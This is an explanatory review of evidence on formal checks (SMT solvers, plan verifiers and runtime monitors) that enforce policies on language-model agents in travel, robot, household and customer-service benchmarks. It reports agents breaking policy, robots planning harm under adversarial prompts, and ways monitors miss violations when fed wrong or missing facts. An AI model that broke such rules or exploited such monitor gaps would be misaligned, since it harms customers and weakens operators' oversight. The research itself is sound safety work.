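# How much formal checking improves the norm compliance of language-model plans: the evidence

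## What is a formal check on a plan, and how is compliance measured?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions one at a time and reading the result of each. In office work the actions are usually tool calls, which are commands to other software, for example to look up a reservation or issue a refund. In a robot they are movements. The model's plan is the sequence of actions it proposes. Much of this work is subject to norms, which are requirements, prohibitions and permissions stated in ordinary language, such as the clauses of an airline's cancellation policy or the safety rules for a kitchen robot.

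The simplest way to make an agent follow a norm is to include the norm in the model's instructions, which works some of the time. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's policy that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, the model tried to send it there.

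A formal check uses a separate program to test whether a language model's plan, or a single action, satisfies a set of encoded rules. Someone first writes these rules by translating the norms, or as many of them as the notation can express, into a formal language with exact semantics. Engineers have long used the same techniques to find faults in hardware and software. The techniques are appealing for agents because the verdict follows logically from the rules and the plan, whereas a second language model acting as judge can make the same mistakes as the first.

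### From a sentence to a formula

Take one clause of an airline's policy: before cancelling a reservation, the agent must verify that the passenger has not flown any of its flights. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a system from Princeton University and the company Snowflake, encode it for τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers under a written policy. With the names slightly simplified, the encoded rule is:

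∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

This means that for every cancellation c there is an earlier flown-status check c′ that concerned the same reservation and returned true. If the check didn't have to concern the same reservation, an agent could check one booking and cancel another. If it didn't have to return true, the agent could learn that the passenger had already flown and cancel anyway.

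The formula applies to the trace, which is the list of tool calls in a run with their inputs and results. The trace excludes what the agent tells the customer between calls. Writing such a formula also requires choices that the sentence leaves open. In the full rule set that He and colleagues used for their experiments, the flown-status check takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number, so the rule also requires that the agent look up the reservation first and that the flights checked be the ones the lookup returned.

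Now suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123 and the model proposes this plan: look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, cancel if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse. No branch of this plan includes the flown-status check, although the plan does follow a different clause of the policy, the one about cancelling within a day.

SOTERIA has the model write its plan in a small programming language with explicit steps and branches, so that a program verifier called Dafny can examine every path before the agent calls any tool. The encoding logs the relevant calls along each path, and Dafny tests the formula against the logs at the end of the path. Here the cancellation log has an entry but the flown-status log is empty, which means no flown-status check came before the cancellation, so Dafny reports an error. SOTERIA rejects the plan and returns a diagnostic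 that identifies the broken rule, which the model uses to write a new version. The corrected plan checks flown status between the lookup and the calculation of hours.

### Where the check sits

Researchers have connected language models to formal tools in three main arrangements, and these do different jobs.

A solver can build the plan itself. The usual tool is an SMT solver, commonly Z3, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together and, if they can, produces values that satisfy them. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a travel planner in which the language model turns the request into code that states the constraints, and Z3, rather than the model, searches for an itinerary that meets them all. For a trip to two cities in five days, the code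 requires the first journey to fall on day 0, the last on day 4 and the middle one somewhere between, and it adds constraints such as the budget and hotel preferences. If no itinerary exists, Z3 returns the unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot hold together. One request failed because there was no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so the language model looked up which other destinations had flights and suggested one of them.

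The cancellation example belongs to plan verification, where the language model writes a complete plan and a checker tests it before execution. People use program verifiers like Dafny for this, as well as model checkers, which explore every state that a system can reach and test whether a property always holds. A model checker needs properties written in a language that can express the order of events, such as temporal logic, which has operators for "at every moment", "at some later moment" and "until". For example, the formula G(bake → F serve) means that whenever the cheesecake is baking, someone serves it at some later moment.

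The cheesecake example comes from *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a planning assistant for everyday users. In the paper's running example, a family counsellor must escort three relatives to another room one at a time, and two pairs of them must never be alone together. GPT-4 proposes an order, the system translates it into the input language of a model checker, and the checker either approves the plan or lists the rules it breaks. The system sends this list to the user and back to GPT-4, which gets three attempts in all before the system asks the user to change something. Users can also mark a rule as soft, so that a plan that breaks it triggers a notice but still counts as valid.

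Plain temporal logic of this sort uses a fixed set of statements and has no variables, so it cannot easily express "the same reservation" when the reservation isn't known in advance. This is one reason the rules for customer-service agents tend to look like the cancellation formula, with "for every call" and "there is a call" in front.

A runtime monitor doesn't need a finished plan, because it tests each action just before execution and blocks any that would break an encoded rule. SOTERIA also includes a runtime monitor, since an agent may deviate from its verified plan. For example, if the agent tries to cancel reservation RES123 with no flown-status check in the trace, the monitor blocks the call and returns the message "No-Flown must precede Cancel-Resv on the same reservation". The agent then runs the check, which returns true, and retries the cancellation successfully.

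Rules about future actions, such as a rule that an agent must close any file it opens, are harder for a monitor to check. When the agent opens a file, it has neither broken nor fulfilled the rule. Agent-C, the monitor that Kamath and colleagues built, gives Z3 the trace so far, the proposed call and the rules to test whether some continuation could still satisfy every rule. Opening the file passes because a closing call can follow, but ending the session with the file still open fails. Requiring every possible continuation to obey the rules would be useless, because an agent can nearly always break one later.

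The choice between verifying a plan beforehand and monitoring its execution depends largely on when information arrives. Plan verification can reject a bad sequence of actions before anything irreversible happens, but it needs the whole plan in advance, and in a conversation the customer may change the request at any turn. A monitor works with real values as they come in, but it can find a problem too late, when earlier permitted actions have already led the agent into a dead end. Research more often covers checks before execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, counts 15 that work before execution and 8 that work at runtime. Another 6 examine the record afterward, which helps with auditing but can't prevent violations.

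### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is sound if everything it approves satisfies the encoded rules. Researchers can prove soundness mathematically, which gives a kind of assurance that testing on a few hundred tasks could not. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C then allows a tool call, the longer trace can still satisfy them. They also prove that every session that ends normally complies with the specification.

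The theorem is about the specification, though, which can differ from the policy the airline wants followed. For the refund clause, Kamath and colleagues encode a condition that the payment method either matches the original one or has "gift_card" in its name, but the policy requires an existing gift card. Taken alone, the condition would also accept the name of a card that the customer does not have, and even a sound checker would approve it. Another rule, or the refund tool itself, may well catch such a case, but the proof does not depend on this. If nobody encodes a clause, no checker can detect a breach of it.

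The proofs also depend on assumptions. Kamath and colleagues assume that the data behind the tools is consistent and that no other process changes it during the run. Plan verification in SOTERIA is sound if each tool behaves as its formal description states and the plan contains no loops; the system rejects plans with loops. Suppose the airline's database records departures an hour after they happen. A passenger boards and the flight departs, but the flown-status check returns true because the record shows no flown flight, and the agent cancels. The trace satisfies the formula even though the agent cancelled a flight that had already been flown, which the clause was meant to prevent.

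Compliance means following a norm as its writers meant it, while conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no encoded rule. Experiments measure conformance, which matches compliance only when the encoded rules are correct and complete. How often norms are translated into rules incorrectly, especially by a language model, is a separate empirical question.

A sound checker may still reject a harmless plan if a rule is too strict or the verifier runs out of time.

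### Conformance, task success and safe success

Conformance is a poor measure by itself because a verifier that refuses everything would have 100% conformance. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls such a verifier "trivially safe but useless".

Task success is the share of tasks the agent completes, whether or not it broke a rule along the way. Benchmarks like τ²-bench decide this largely by comparing the final database with the state it should be in, so the steps the agent took to get there don't count. He et al. describe a run in which an unguarded agent cancelled two reservations without checking whether flights on either had already been flown. The benchmark gave it full credit because the reservations were supposed to end up cancelled.

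Safe success combines the two. It is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no violation. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write it as

safe success = (1/n) · Σᵢ Rewardᵢ · (1 − Violationᵢ)

where n is the number of tasks, Rewardᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and Violationᵢ is 1 if the run contained at least one violation and 0 otherwise. A task adds to the sum only when the reward is 1 and the violation is 0. Subtracting safe success from task success leaves what Sah and colleagues call unsafe success, the tasks that an agent finished by breaking a rule. One violation in a run counts the same as ten.

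Completion, safe success and conformance can differ widely. In experiments by He and colleagues, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, with the policy in its instructions and no other safeguard, completed 48% of the 50 airline tasks. Its safe success was 34% and its conformance 64%. It broke rules in 7 of the 24 tasks it completed and in 11 of the 26 it failed.

Papers name their measures differently, so comparing results by name alone can be badly misleading. In the tables of He and colleagues, "utility" means task success and "success rate" means safe success. Kamath and colleagues use "utility" for safe success. Studies also differ in who or what detects violations, and some compute the score from the same encoded rules that the monitor enforced.

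A hypothetical example shows how adding a monitor changes the measures. Without a monitor, an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60. It commits violations in 20 of the tasks it completes and 10 of the 40 it fails. A monitor then blocks the offending action in all 30 violating runs. In 5 of them, the agent recovers and completes the task by a permitted route; in the other 25, it fails. The remaining 70 runs, by assumption, stay the same.

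| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 40 | 45 |
| Completed, with a violation | 20 | 0 |
| Failed, no violation | 30 | 55 |
| Failed, with a violation | 10 | 0 |
| Conformance | 70% | 100% |
| Task success | 60% | 45% |
| Safe success | 40% | 45% |

The monitor raises conformance by 30 points and safe success by 5, but lowers task success by 15. An abstract that reported only the gain in conformance would make the monitor look like a clear success, and a product manager who saw only the drop in task success would switch it off. That drop needs careful interpretation because the 20 completions that disappeared had been achieved in ways the policy forbade.

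Blocking alone brings conformance to 100%. Safe success increases only if the agent recovers after being blocked, which here happens in 5 of 30 blocked runs (about 17%). If the agent had recovered in all 30, safe success would have reached 70% and task success would have risen from 60% to 70%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the other 70 runs. If the monitor also stops harmless actions, some of the 40 clean completions will be lost, and if more than 5 are lost, the agent does less acceptable work with the monitor than without it. The assumption could also understate the benefit of checking. In SOTERIA, the agent receives the verified plan as a guide, which may help it complete tasks where it would otherwise have broken no rule but failed.

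## How much do violations fall in robot, household and travel planning?

Robots and simulated homes suit formal checks well. A rule against picking up the phone is short, and a simulator always tracks whether the robot is holding the phone. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested a runtime monitor, which they call a safety chip, in VirtualHome, a simulator where an agent walks through rooms and handles objects. They gave GPT-4 twenty household tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge, along with one to five rules, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

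The agent could finish every task without breaking a rule, and the prompt contained the right sequence of actions for a differently worded version of the same goal. Because the prompt had more or less supplied the plan, completing the task was easy, and the hard part was fitting the rules into that plan.

Experts in temporal logic wrote the rules in English, GPT-4 translated them into formulas, and the experts checked the translation. The monitor converts the formulas into an automaton, a map of permitted states and the moves between them, and blocks any action that would leave the agent unable to satisfy the rules. GPT-4 then explains the violation in words, and the agent proposes another action.

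In the more realistic set of runs, which had rules about objects as well as rooms, an agent that had not been told the rules happened to obey them 30% of the time. Putting the rules in its instructions raised conformance to 56%, and more exact wording from the experts raised it to 62%. With the monitor and the checked formulas, conformance was 100%. In a simpler set, where every rule concerned the order of visiting four rooms, the figures were 38%, 56%, 54% and 100%. Across the two sets, the monitor added 38 to 46 percentage points for an agent that had already read the rules, and the gain over the uninformed agent was 62 to 70 points.

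The perfect conformance follows from the design, since the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation. The design did not guarantee task success, which was 98% in both sets. With the original rules in its instructions and no monitor, the agent completed every task, so its safe success equalled its conformance of 56%. With the monitor, safe success was 98%.

The experts' checking of GPT-4's formulas also helped. Without it, conformance was 84% in the simple set and 94% in the realistic one, and task success fell to 76% and 88%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in task success to mistranslated rules.

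They also tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules per task. GPT-4 obeyed all the rules in its instructions in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, and in none with more than five. With the monitor, conformance stayed at 100% throughout, and the robot still completed 98% of its tasks. The experiment was very small, with each task run twice at each setting, but GPT-4's decline was steep. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task itself. The agent with the monitor stopped, while the agents without it carried on and broke the rules.

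### When a solver builds the plan

The largest gains on ordinary requests come from travel planning, where the language model does not choose the itinerary. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States, a plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so the pass rate measures something similar to safe success.

Hao and colleagues compared their solver-based planner with models that wrote the plan themselves. On the 1,000 test requests, GPT-4 passed 4.4% when given all the necessary information and 0.6% when it had to collect it with tools. When the Z3 solver did the search, GPT-4 passed 90.2% and Claude 3 Opus 93.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest unaided model they tried, passed 10.0% of the 180 validation requests, compared with 93.3% for the solver system with either GPT-4 or Claude.

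The researchers wrote three worked examples by hand to show the model how to turn a request into steps and the steps into code, and they tuned the prompts on the benchmark's training requests. The language model then wrote the constraints for each new request. The method still depends on a capable model. With Mistral Large, the pass rate was only 67.8%. That version often delivered no plan, but 97% of the plans it delivered on the test set were correct. A traveller would probably rather have no itinerary than one with a faulty connection.

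The more constraints a plan has, the more likely it is to break at least one. On the validation requests, unaided GPT-4 met about 80% of the individual common-sense constraints (conditions any sensible trip should meet), but only 17% of its plans met all of them. Similarly, if a model meets each of eight constraints independently with probability 0.8, it meets all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. A solver considers the constraints jointly and discards any candidate plan that breaks one.

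Checking a model's own plan also helps, though apparently less. Hao and colleagues cite LLM-Modulo, an earlier system in which external critics check the model's itinerary and report any faults so the model can try again. It reached 65% on TravelPlanner with o1-preview and 20% with GPT-4 Turbo. With the critics, o1-preview met many of the requests it had failed alone, but it still had to find a valid itinerary itself. Z3 finds one if one exists, provided that the encoding is right and the search finishes in time. Only 1.3% of requests ran past the 30-minute limit.

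Travel planning suits this method unusually well. There are only a few kinds of constraints, the designers know them in advance, and the request and the database together contain everything the solver needs. The same is true of the other problems on which Hao and colleagues tried the system, such as allocating tasks and finding the shortest tour of several cities. Across four such problems with 25 scenarios each, GPT-4o with the solver found the best answer in 72% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for a baseline that used GPT-4o with tools.

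A small mismatch in wording can remove the advantage. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested a classical planning program, Fast Downward, on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Fast Downward solved every task when the goals used the same vocabulary as the action descriptions. The researchers then changed the goals so that, for instance, an object had to be "heated" where the action description used "hot". Fast Downward solved 59 of 134 tasks and failed all 75 that involved heating, cleaning or cooling. In the researchers' own planner, a language model matches the words, proposes a plan and repairs it, while a validator tests the result. This planner solved 98.5% of the tasks with or without the mismatch. These tests measured whether a plan could be carried out, not whether it obeyed a norm, but an encoded norm can fail to match the action descriptions in the same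 way.

### How often would the robot have broken the rule?

A check can only remove violations that the model would otherwise commit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example. It describes RoboGuard, a system that tests the plans of a robot controlled by GPT-4o. The designers wrote three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A second copy of GPT-4o, which never sees the user's instructions, turned these rules into temporal-logic formulas about the rooms and objects around the robot. A program then tested each plan against the formulas.

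The researchers asked for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, each in ten wordings and three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per condition. Under the most effective adversarial prompts, the share of trials with an unsafe plan fell from 92.3% without the guard to 2.3% with it. When the user simply asked for the harmful behaviour, GPT-4o refused nearly every time, and the rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. The unguarded rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so that difference is hard to distinguish from no change.

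The 90-point drop therefore measures protection against hostile users, and is a poor guide to how much a warehouse would gain if its staff gave the robot honest instructions. The results for direct requests don't show this either, because those requests are openly harmful, while an honest worker might set an ordinary task that happens to take the robot through a hazardous area.

The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, both with and without RoboGuard. This suggests few false alarms, but the tasks only involved finding objects and inspecting harmless places, so the rules were unlikely to block them. In tests of 35 harmful requests on a physical robot, RoboGuard reduced unsafe behaviour under adversarial prompts from 100% to 0%. Direct requests produced no unsafe behaviour even without the check. The remaining failures in simulation came from incomplete formulas. For example, GPT-4o sometimes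 did not account for a hammer's use as a weapon, and the program then correctly enforced the incomplete rule.

### Fewer unsafe runs, fewer finished tasks

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions by a household agent, a figure cited in the systematic review by Dantas and colleagues. The study tested GPT-4o-mini on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks with safety rules. In the paper's example, a robot starts cooking and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The rule forbids it to be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and a monitor that waits until the tenth minute may act too late.

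ProbGuard tries to predict violations before they happen. Domain experts define the unsafe states. The system records 30 runs of each task and uses them to build a Markov chain, which is a table of how often the agent passes from one state to another. A model checker uses this table to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the system either adds a warning to the model's prompt or stops the run.

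Warning the agent when its probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37% and an absolute one of about 27 percentage points. Task completion also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. Stopping the run at the same threshold cut the unsafe rate to 2.60% but left only 10.42% of tasks completed. Lowering the stopping threshold to 0.3 gave roughly the same completion rate as the warnings (48.96%) but about twice the unsafe rate (29.17%), evidently because a warned agent could change course.

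It is less certain whether safe success rose. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues counted each run as either unsafe or completed, never both. If so, completion is the same as safe success, and the warnings lowered it by almost 12 points while leaving 38% of runs neither unsafe nor completed. If some unsafe runs also counted as completed, safe success was below 59% without the monitor, and the warnings could have raised it.

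ProbGuard is also a weaker formal check than the others. Its model checker calculates exactly, but from estimated probabilities. According to the paper's analysis, certifying a household model takes at least 530 runs, but the experiments used 30. The warning mode doesn't block anything, so the agent can ignore it. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

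A monitor can reduce violations without reducing the number of finished tasks if it can supply a better action itself. Nukapotula and colleagues also fitted such a monitor to a driving system based on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. The monitor predicts the next five steps for each candidate action. If the chosen action would break a rule and a vehicle or pedestrian is close, the monitor substitutes the candidate with the widest safety margin. On the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and all infractions from 20 to 7, while the overall driving score rose slightly, from 63.0 to 65.6.

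The researchers derived these rules from recordings of human driving, without an expert writing them. They treated the recordings as examples of acceptable behaviour and made distorted copies in which, for instance, the car drove too fast or too close to the car in front. A search program guided by a language model then looked for formulas that the originals satisfied and the copies violated. It recovered rules such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. Applied to recordings of people steering robots along pavements, the same method produced 17 limits on matters such as distance from pedestrians.

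The researchers applied the pavement rules to two navigation programs, neither of them a language model, in 1,839 simulated episodes among people. For one program, the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell by about half, from 38.1% to 18.5%, and the success rate went from 58.7% to 57.6%. For the other, collisions fell from 30.1% to 5.2% and the success rate barely changed. The paper's headline reductions of 82% and 93% are larger because they count only avoidable contacts, in which the robot was moving forward with the person in front of it.

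Unlike the safety chip's perfect score, these results could have exposed a bad rule, because the simulator counted collisions independently of the formulas. The learned rules are imprecise. They flagged 52% of the recorded stretches of navigation that contained a contact with a person and 22% of those that did not. The evidence from the language-model driver is also limited, with only 18 collisions across the two conditions. On a physical robot, a simpler distance monitor, rather than the learned rules, triggered the changes of plan.

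### Which studies test norms?

The table compares each result with the most similar baseline that used the same language model. In the row for Yang and colleagues, the baseline agent had the experts' original rules in its instructions, while the monitor used the checked formulas.

| Study | Tasks and model | Source of the rules | Violations, without → with check | Task success, without → with check |
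|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated household, realistic set; GPT-4 | Experts wrote them and checked GPT-4's formulas | 44% → 0% | 100% → 98% |
| Hao and colleagues | 1,000 trips; GPT-4 | Model, from researchers' examples | Included in task success | 4.4% → 90.2% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, direct requests | Simulated robot; GPT-4o | Designers' three rules, formulas by GPT-4o | 1.3% → 0.2% | 100% → 100% (separate safe tasks) |
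| Ravichandran and colleagues, adversarial prompts | As above | As above | 92.3% → 2.3% | As above |
| Wang and colleagues, warning | Simulated household; GPT-4o-mini | Experts defined unsafe states | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, stopping | As above | As above | 40.6% → 2.6% | 59.4% → 10.4% |
| Nukapotula and colleagues | Simulated driving; Qwen2.5-VL | Search program, from recorded driving | 14 → 4 collisions | Driving score 63.0 → 65.6 |

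The travel result differs from the others because TravelPlanner mostly tests wishes and practical feasibility. Travellers can raise their own budgets, for example. Hao and colleagues tested their system on 39 requests that no trip could satisfy. It proposed changes, such as a different airline or a larger budget, to simulated travellers, who accepted some and refused others. Within ten rounds, it found a feasible trip in 78.6% of cases on average. This kind of negotiation is useful when the obstacle is a preference, such as one for non-stop flights, but an agent that drops a prohibition to finish the job commits the violation that the check was supposed to prevent.

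The other four studies do test norms, but the norms vary in seriousness. Many of the safety chip's rules are arbitrary, such as a ban on going to the bedside table before the bookshelf. They usefully test whether an agent can follow an unfamiliar instruction, but nobody would be hurt if it failed. RoboGuard's rules against injuring people and ProbGuard's rule about the stove are much closer to what a safety officer would write. Traffic law is clearly a set of norms, but the distances that robot operators kept from pedestrians are habits, which may be stricter or laxer than what their employer requires.

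Only Yang and colleagues compare a check on norms with an agent that has the same rules in its instructions. Without such a baseline, part of the measured gain may come simply from telling the system the rules. Some systems have hardly been tested on norm compliance. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) describes a language model that controls connected devices, with an SMT solver that enforces safety constraints across them. Most of its test tasks involve a single rule and no constraints across devices, so the paper demonstrates the enforcement only on a worked example.

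### Old baselines

The unaided models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones. Yang and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the robot and household studies used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The 83-point gap between o1-preview and the solver on TravelPlanner dates from 2024. These figures are therefore not estimates of the gain a developer would see today. None of the experiments measures how often a leading 2026 model, with the rules in its instructions, would break them in a kitchen or on a robot.

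Newer evidence from software tasks suggests that stronger models may gain less from checking. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), seven recent open-weight models carried out procedures of up to 50 tool calls. A monitor blocked each violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. The monitor raised the weighted share of rules obeyed for five models, with the largest gains among the weakest, but two strong models did slightly worse with it. The benchmark's tools perform artificial integer arithmetic, so the result applies only loosely to robots. It agrees, however, with RoboGuard's figures for direct requests, where GPT-4o already refused almost 99% of the time and the check could add only about one percentage point.

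## How much do violations fall when agents act through business software?

Most experiments on office work use the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench or its predecessor, τ-bench. The agent has the company's policy in its instructions and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that gives the customer's identity and request, and sometimes a reply to use if the agent refuses.

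The tools often carry out calls that the policy forbids. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. Kamath and colleagues describe a task in which a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent looked up the order at once, even though DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy, was supervising it. The tool returned the order details, and the agent disclosed them without having identified the customer. A real shop would probably build some of these restrictions into its software. Violation rates on these benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent obeys a policy that the software does not enforce.

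The benchmark's score depends on the final database and on whether the agent gave the customer any information the task requires, so the premature lookup of Sofia Li's order doesn't affect it. Researchers who want to count violations have to add their own measure.

The simulated customer and the agent behave differently from run to run, so researchers repeat each task and report pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With three successes in four attempts, the estimate is 3/4 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. According to *Tau-Bench*, an online guide to the benchmark, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

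### Agent-C tests each call as the model writes it

Agent-C, the runtime monitor that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, enforces rules about the order of tool calls and about the data behind the tools. A developer writes the rules with a few predicates, such as "before" and "after". For Sofia Li's case, one rule requires that a successful search for the customer come before any order lookup, and that the customer found be the owner of the order. Agent-C turns this into first-order logic. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

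∀t. callₜ = LookUpOrder(o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t. callₜ′ = FindCustomer ∧ resultₜ′ = owner(o)

This means if the agent looks up order o at step t, it must have searched for the customer at some earlier step t′, and the search must have returned the owner of o. The conversation may not reveal who owns the order, so Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database just before the lookup would run, using a function that the tool's developer supplies. A customer who lies about owning the order therefore can't affect the value that the solver receives.

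How Agent-C applies Z3's test to a proposed call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which developers can run on their own computers, Agent-C controls how the text is generated. The model writes the tool's name, then its arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool expects a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument. If Z3 finds that the completed call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and generates another, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

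Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities that this method needs, so with Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C waits for the whole call, tests it and, if it fails, prompts the model again with the full input. In both versions, the model receives an error message if it hasn't produced an acceptable call after a set number of attempts. Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Both achieved 100% conformance, but deleting and regenerating gave higher safe success than prompting again in both retail (42% against 37%) and airline tasks (39% against 37%).

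In the main experiment, the researchers ran 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench three times each. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the same model without Agent-C.

| Model | Retail conformance | Retail safe success | Airline conformance | Airline safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% → 100% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% → 100% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 30.7% → 100% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
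| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The Qwen models broke at least one rule in most tasks. Agent-C removed all of these violations and raised safe success by 18 to 35 points. Claude and GPT-5 broke rules in 7% to 8% of retail tasks and 29% to 30% of airline tasks. Agent-C removed all of these violations too, but safe success rose by less than 5 points in each case, and by less than 2 points for Claude on airline tasks. For a company that already uses a strong model, the evidence supports buying a monitor to stop forbidden actions, but hardly to serve more customers.

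The paper's abstract gives a lower starting point for Claude, with conformance rising from 77.4% to 100%. The 77.4% matches an average over the ordinary tasks and 34 adversarial ones. With ordinary customers alone, Claude's conformance was about 86%, weighted by the number of tasks.

In the adversarial tasks, 17 for each business, the customer pursues something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order, and the prompts include text meant to make the agent break the policy. The researchers listed by hand the sequence of calls that would do the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence in 29% of the retail tasks and 12% of the airline tasks, while GPT-5 did so in 4% and 2%. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any of the harmful sequences. The samples are small (29% of 17 is five tasks), but Claude had obeyed the retail policy slightly more often than GPT-5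 when the customers were honest, which suggests that tests with ordinary customers alone are not enough to judge whether an agent needs a monitor.

### AgentSpec with rules written by experts

Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, an earlier monitor from 2025. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a condition to test and an action to take if the test fails. The researchers wrote the two policies as AgentSpec rules themselves and had the monitor reject any call that broke a rule.

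With the three Qwen models, AgentSpec raised conformance from between 23% and 38% without a monitor to between 84% and 86% on the retail tasks and between 65% and 79% on the airline tasks. Its expert-written rules removed most of the violations, but the monitor still missed some. Some agents took other actions before identifying the customer, and some cancelled flights against the policy.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the difference partly to AgentSpec's rule language, which cannot refer to the data behind the tools. For example, a rule based only on the tool calls might confirm that the agent identified a customer, but not that this customer owns the order.

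The comparison deserves some caution because Agent-C's developers wrote the rules for AgentSpec, and AgentSpec's own developers might have found better encodings. AgentSpec also did better than Agent-C on one measure, safe success with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7% versus 35.8%), although the AgentSpec agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the tasks.

### When a language model supplies the facts

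A solver's verdict depends on both the rules and the facts it receives. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) tests a monitor in which a language model provides those facts. The researchers used the airline tasks of τ²-bench because the policy is the more complex one, at 1,242 words, and the agent has 13 tools. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks four times with the monitor and four times without. A language model helped draft the encoded rules, which the researchers then corrected by hand.

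For each tool, an expert lists the variables the rules depend on, such as the customer's membership tier or the time since booking. When GPT-4.1 proposes a call, GPT-4o fills in the variables' values from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then checks whether permitting the call is consistent with the rules and those values. If it isn't, the monitor blocks the call and returns the conflicting constraints to the agent. The agent can try up to three new plans before control returns to the customer.

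This check can miss violations even if Z3 makes no mistake. Suppose a customer says that she booked last night, but the database shows that she booked three days ago. If GPT-4o relies on the customer's statement and enters 12 hours as the time since booking, Z3 will correctly find that this value satisfies the rule about cancelling within a day. A missing value can also let a violation through. Z3 approves a call if any assignment of values to the unknown variables satisfies the rules, so if GPT-4o enters no booking time and nothing else constrains it, Z3 can use one that permits the cancellation.

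Agent-C has a narrower version of the same weakness. Some actions require the customer's explicit approval, which the customer gives in ordinary conversation that a solver cannot process. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool that records the approval in the trace. The solver, Z3, can establish that the agent used this tool before making a change, but the rule protects the customer only if the agent reserves the tool for cases where the customer has agreed.

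In the experiment by Winston and colleagues, about half of the agent's write calls, the calls that change the database, were invalid without the monitor, and 29% were invalid with it. Invalid calls therefore fell from about one per correct call to about 0.4. Because the agent also made slightly fewer correct calls with the monitor, the number of invalid calls fell by roughly 60% or more.

But "invalid" seems to mean that a call doesn't match the benchmark's answer key, whether or not the policy forbids it. Winston and colleagues compare the agent's calls with the write calls in the key, and describe the results in terms of precision (the share of the agent's calls that were right) and recall (the share of the calls in the key that the agent made). On that reading, an agent that books the wrong one of two permitted flights has made an invalid call without violating the policy. A call would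 also count as valid if the agent cancelled a reservation, in line with the key, but skipped the check that the policy requires first, as in the run that He and colleagues describe. Some answer keys are also wrong, and *Benchmark*, a Princeton University page, presents a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline set that keeps only 26 of its 50 tasks.

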